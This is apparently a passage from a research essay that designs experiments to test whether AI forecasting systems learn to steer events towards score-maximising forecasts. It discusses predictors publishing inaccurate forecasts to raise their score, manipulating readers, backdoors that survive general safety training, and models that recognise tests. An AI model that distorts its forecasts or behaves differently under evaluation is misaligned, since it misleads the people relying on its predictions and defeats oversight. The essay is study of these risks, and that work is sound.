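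On the early view, a predictor trained on scores it could influence should follow the best-scoring forecast upwards. On the other two views, a weak predictor trained on past records might stay at 60%, either because it lacks the skill to steer (the late view) or because it has no incentive to (the design view). The separate questions help distinguish these two explanations. A predictor that correctly names 80% as the best-scoring forecast but still publishes 60% has the skill needed for this game and isn't using it.

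Chan also describes a response in which extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the light would otherwise come on 30% of the time, the correct forecast under this formula is about 32% and the best-scoring one is about 35%. A steerer's forecasts should therefore be closer to 50% than the correct forecast in this version and further from 50% in the other, whereas a predictor that is merely biased towards extreme numbers would not change direction between the two.

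This study would not show whether the predictor could estimate α for itself by observing real readers, or whether a more capable predictor would behave the same way.

### From past records to live forecasts

The third study would test whether steering can appear without practice. Researchers would train predictors on a fixed record of resolved questions that excludes the predictors' own past forecasts. They would choose between versions only by accuracy on that record, and omit any later training on human ratings. They would then freeze the predictors and place them in a new version of the light game.

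In 40% of rounds, a simulated reader controls the light. If the reader sees a forecast, it switches the light on with the forecast probability. If the forecast is sealed until the round is over, the reader tosses a coin. In the other 60% of rounds, the light comes on 30% of the time whatever the forecast. The true probability is 38% when the forecast is sealed. A published forecast matches the true probability only at 30%, the single fixed point. Three kinds of predictor would give three different answers in this setup.

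| Predictor | Forecast when sealed | Forecast when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its readers | 38% | 38% |
| Takes readers into account and reports honestly | 38% | 30% |
| Seeks the best expected score | 38% | 0% |

Everyone expects weak predictors to publish 38% or 30%. They disagree about predictors that understand the game well. Langosco's argument implies that such a predictor may publish 0% even though nothing in its training rewarded influence. People who hold the design view expect 38% or 30% at every level of skill, provided that training left out the effects of forecasts. So do those on the early view who think that only a training signal can produce steering. This study is therefore the best test of the late view's claim about generalisation, and researchers can include quite capable models because only a light is at stake.

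A forecast of 0% would need checking, because a language model may treat any mention of a score as an instruction to maximise it. Researchers should repeat the game without mentioning the score, and again with a plain request for an honest probability. If the model steers only when the score is mentioned, it may just be following what it took to be the instructions.

Honest answers would also leave some doubt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily test or certify consequence-invariant training from a predictor's behaviour alone. A predictor might publish 30% in every light game and still behave differently when asked about a bank.

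### Continuing the training on live outcomes

For the fourth study, researchers would make three copies of each predictor from the third and continue training them in the same game:

- The sealed copy learns only from rounds in which nobody saw its forecast. It should stay near 38%.
- The retrained copy learns from published forecasts by gradient descent that treats each outcome as given. It should settle near 30%.
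- The competing copy tries out several forecasts, publishes each in its own round, and reinforces those that score better. It should move towards 0%.

The researchers would record where each copy settles and how many rounds it takes. They can identify the best-scoring forecast because they wrote the rules of the game. Identifying it would be much harder with real readers.

On the early view, the competing copies should steer even when the models are small, and larger models should probably learn faster. If steering requires planning, as the late view holds, the small models should fail. Their failure would be surprising in this game, because every small step down from 30% improves the score. The late view is more likely to be right in the two-answer game if the predictor starts at the harder answer, because trial and error in small steps won't reach the easier one.

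A second stage would test whether developers can correct the problem. Researchers would retrain the competing copies on sealed forecasts, then test them in new games with different readers. Hudson's small networks largely unlearned their misreporting, but Canale's pilot had mixed results. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but at four of the five sizes it survived general safety training. Correcting steering only in familiar games might likewise leave it intact in others.

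For the early view to be useful, the correction has to carry over to new games and keep working as models grow. Someone who holds the late view expects the correction to fail in larger models. Comparing corrected copies with sealed copies tests the design view. If corrected copies still steer in some new games and sealed copies never do, preventing the incentive works better than removing its effects afterwards. How far the results apply to companies' products would depend on which kind of live training the companies use, which the study wouldn't show.

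### Withholding real forecasts at random

The fifth study uses real events. A developer records its system's forecast for each question, then tosses a coin to decide whether to publish it or seal it until the event is over. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in outcomes between the published and sealed groups comes from publication.

Ordinary records usually can't provide this comparison. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that if a predictor always gives the same forecast for the same facts, data on the facts, forecasts and outcomes can't in general separate the forecast's effect from the facts' effect. For example, if a newspaper predicts bank runs mainly at weak banks, more runs will follow its high forecasts even if nobody reads them. Randomly varying the forecasts solves this problem, as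 long as the developer records what it published.

The developer should count how often the outcome favoured by the forecast happens, because forecasts that make some events likelier and others less likely could otherwise cancel out. Suppose the favoured outcome happens 50% of the time when the forecast is sealed and 52% when it is published. The number of questions needed in each group is roughly

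(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. A developer therefore needs about 10,000 questions in each group. Detecting a five-point shift would require about 1,600, and a one-point shift about 39,000.

At 500 questions a day, the rate at which FutureWorld trains its models, 20,000 questions would take 40 days. A company that sealed only one forecast in ten would need about 54,000 questions in total, and a counterfactual oracle that hides one in a hundred would need about half a million.

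Related questions increase the sample needed, because the developer has to seal them together so that one answer doesn't reveal another. If the questions come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 19,000 questions in each arm. The developer should also leave urgent warnings out of the experiment, since sealing one could hurt people.

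Economists have run field experiments on one part of this process, how forecasts affect what people do. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes one by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, who gave a random subset of firms a forecast of economic growth and recorded the firms' decisions six months later. In *The Value of Forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2023) used a randomised trial to study long-range weather forecasts for farmers in India. Neither experiment tests whether a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, because farmers can't change the weather and a small group of firms can hardly change national growth.

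A two-point shift would show that the system's forecasts influence events, but not that the system is steering them, since an honest warning can change events just as much. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing statistically for steering, by checking whether a system reliably produces a result that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. Here, that would mean showing that the system chose its forecasts for their effects on the score.

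The developer could look for that by asking for two forecasts on each question, one that the system expects to be published and one that it expects to be sealed. A difference alone wouldn't prove steering. For the newspaper's bank, an honest system might give 20% when sealed and 10% when published, because 10% is the fixed point it would reach by allowing for readers' reactions. Published forecasts of 3% or 100% would score better than 10% but be less accurate, so a consistent pattern of such choices would be evidence of steering.

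The developer therefore has to estimate the fixed points, which requires knowing how outcomes respond to different published figures. After telling readers, it could randomly raise some forecasts by five points and lower others by five. With an influence slope of 0.4, outcomes in the two groups would differ by four points, and detecting that difference would take about 2,500 questions per group. With a slope of 0.1, it would take about 39,000 per group. Even then, the developer would learn only the average response, and readers might respond differently to a forecast about their own bank.

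If the early view is right, systems that steer here should already have steered in the games. If the late view is right, we should expect that some of them did not. If the design view is right, systems trained without any reward for influence may change events, but their forecasts shouldn't shift systematically towards better scores.

### Which results should change minds

Someone who holds the late view should become much less confident in it if small models learn to steer in the fourth study and written forecasts correctly predict how the tendency grows. They should also become less confident if a capable predictor in the third study can name the best-scoring forecast but keeps publishing 30%, though this is weaker evidence if the predictor shows signs of recognising the test.

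The strongest evidence against the early view would be a system that passed a well-designed series of games and then steered real events. A sudden jump that no one had predicted in writing would be nearly as strong, especially if measurements of component skills had not indicated it either. If researchers could not correct steering in larger models, the view would be less useful in practice, even if the tests had found the problem in time.

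The strongest evidence against the design view would be a predictor that gives 0% in the third study even though its training demonstrably followed the consequence-invariant rule. One such predictor could be an accident, but several trained independently would suggest that removing the direct incentive isn't enough. If instead the fixed-record predictors never steer while the competing copies do, people who hold either of the other views should put more weight on training.

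Some results that attract attention should hardly change anyone's mind. A null result from one weak model is expected under all three views, unless the model's training rewarded influence and the test gave the model a fair chance to exert it. If a chatbot manipulates readers because a researcher told it to, that shows only that it is able to. A famous forecast that comes true is also weak evidence, and so is a long record of good calibration, since Perdomo shows that perfectly calibrated predictions can still lead people into a poor outcome.

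A model's statement that it would never steer outcomes is also weak evidence, because the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour poorly.
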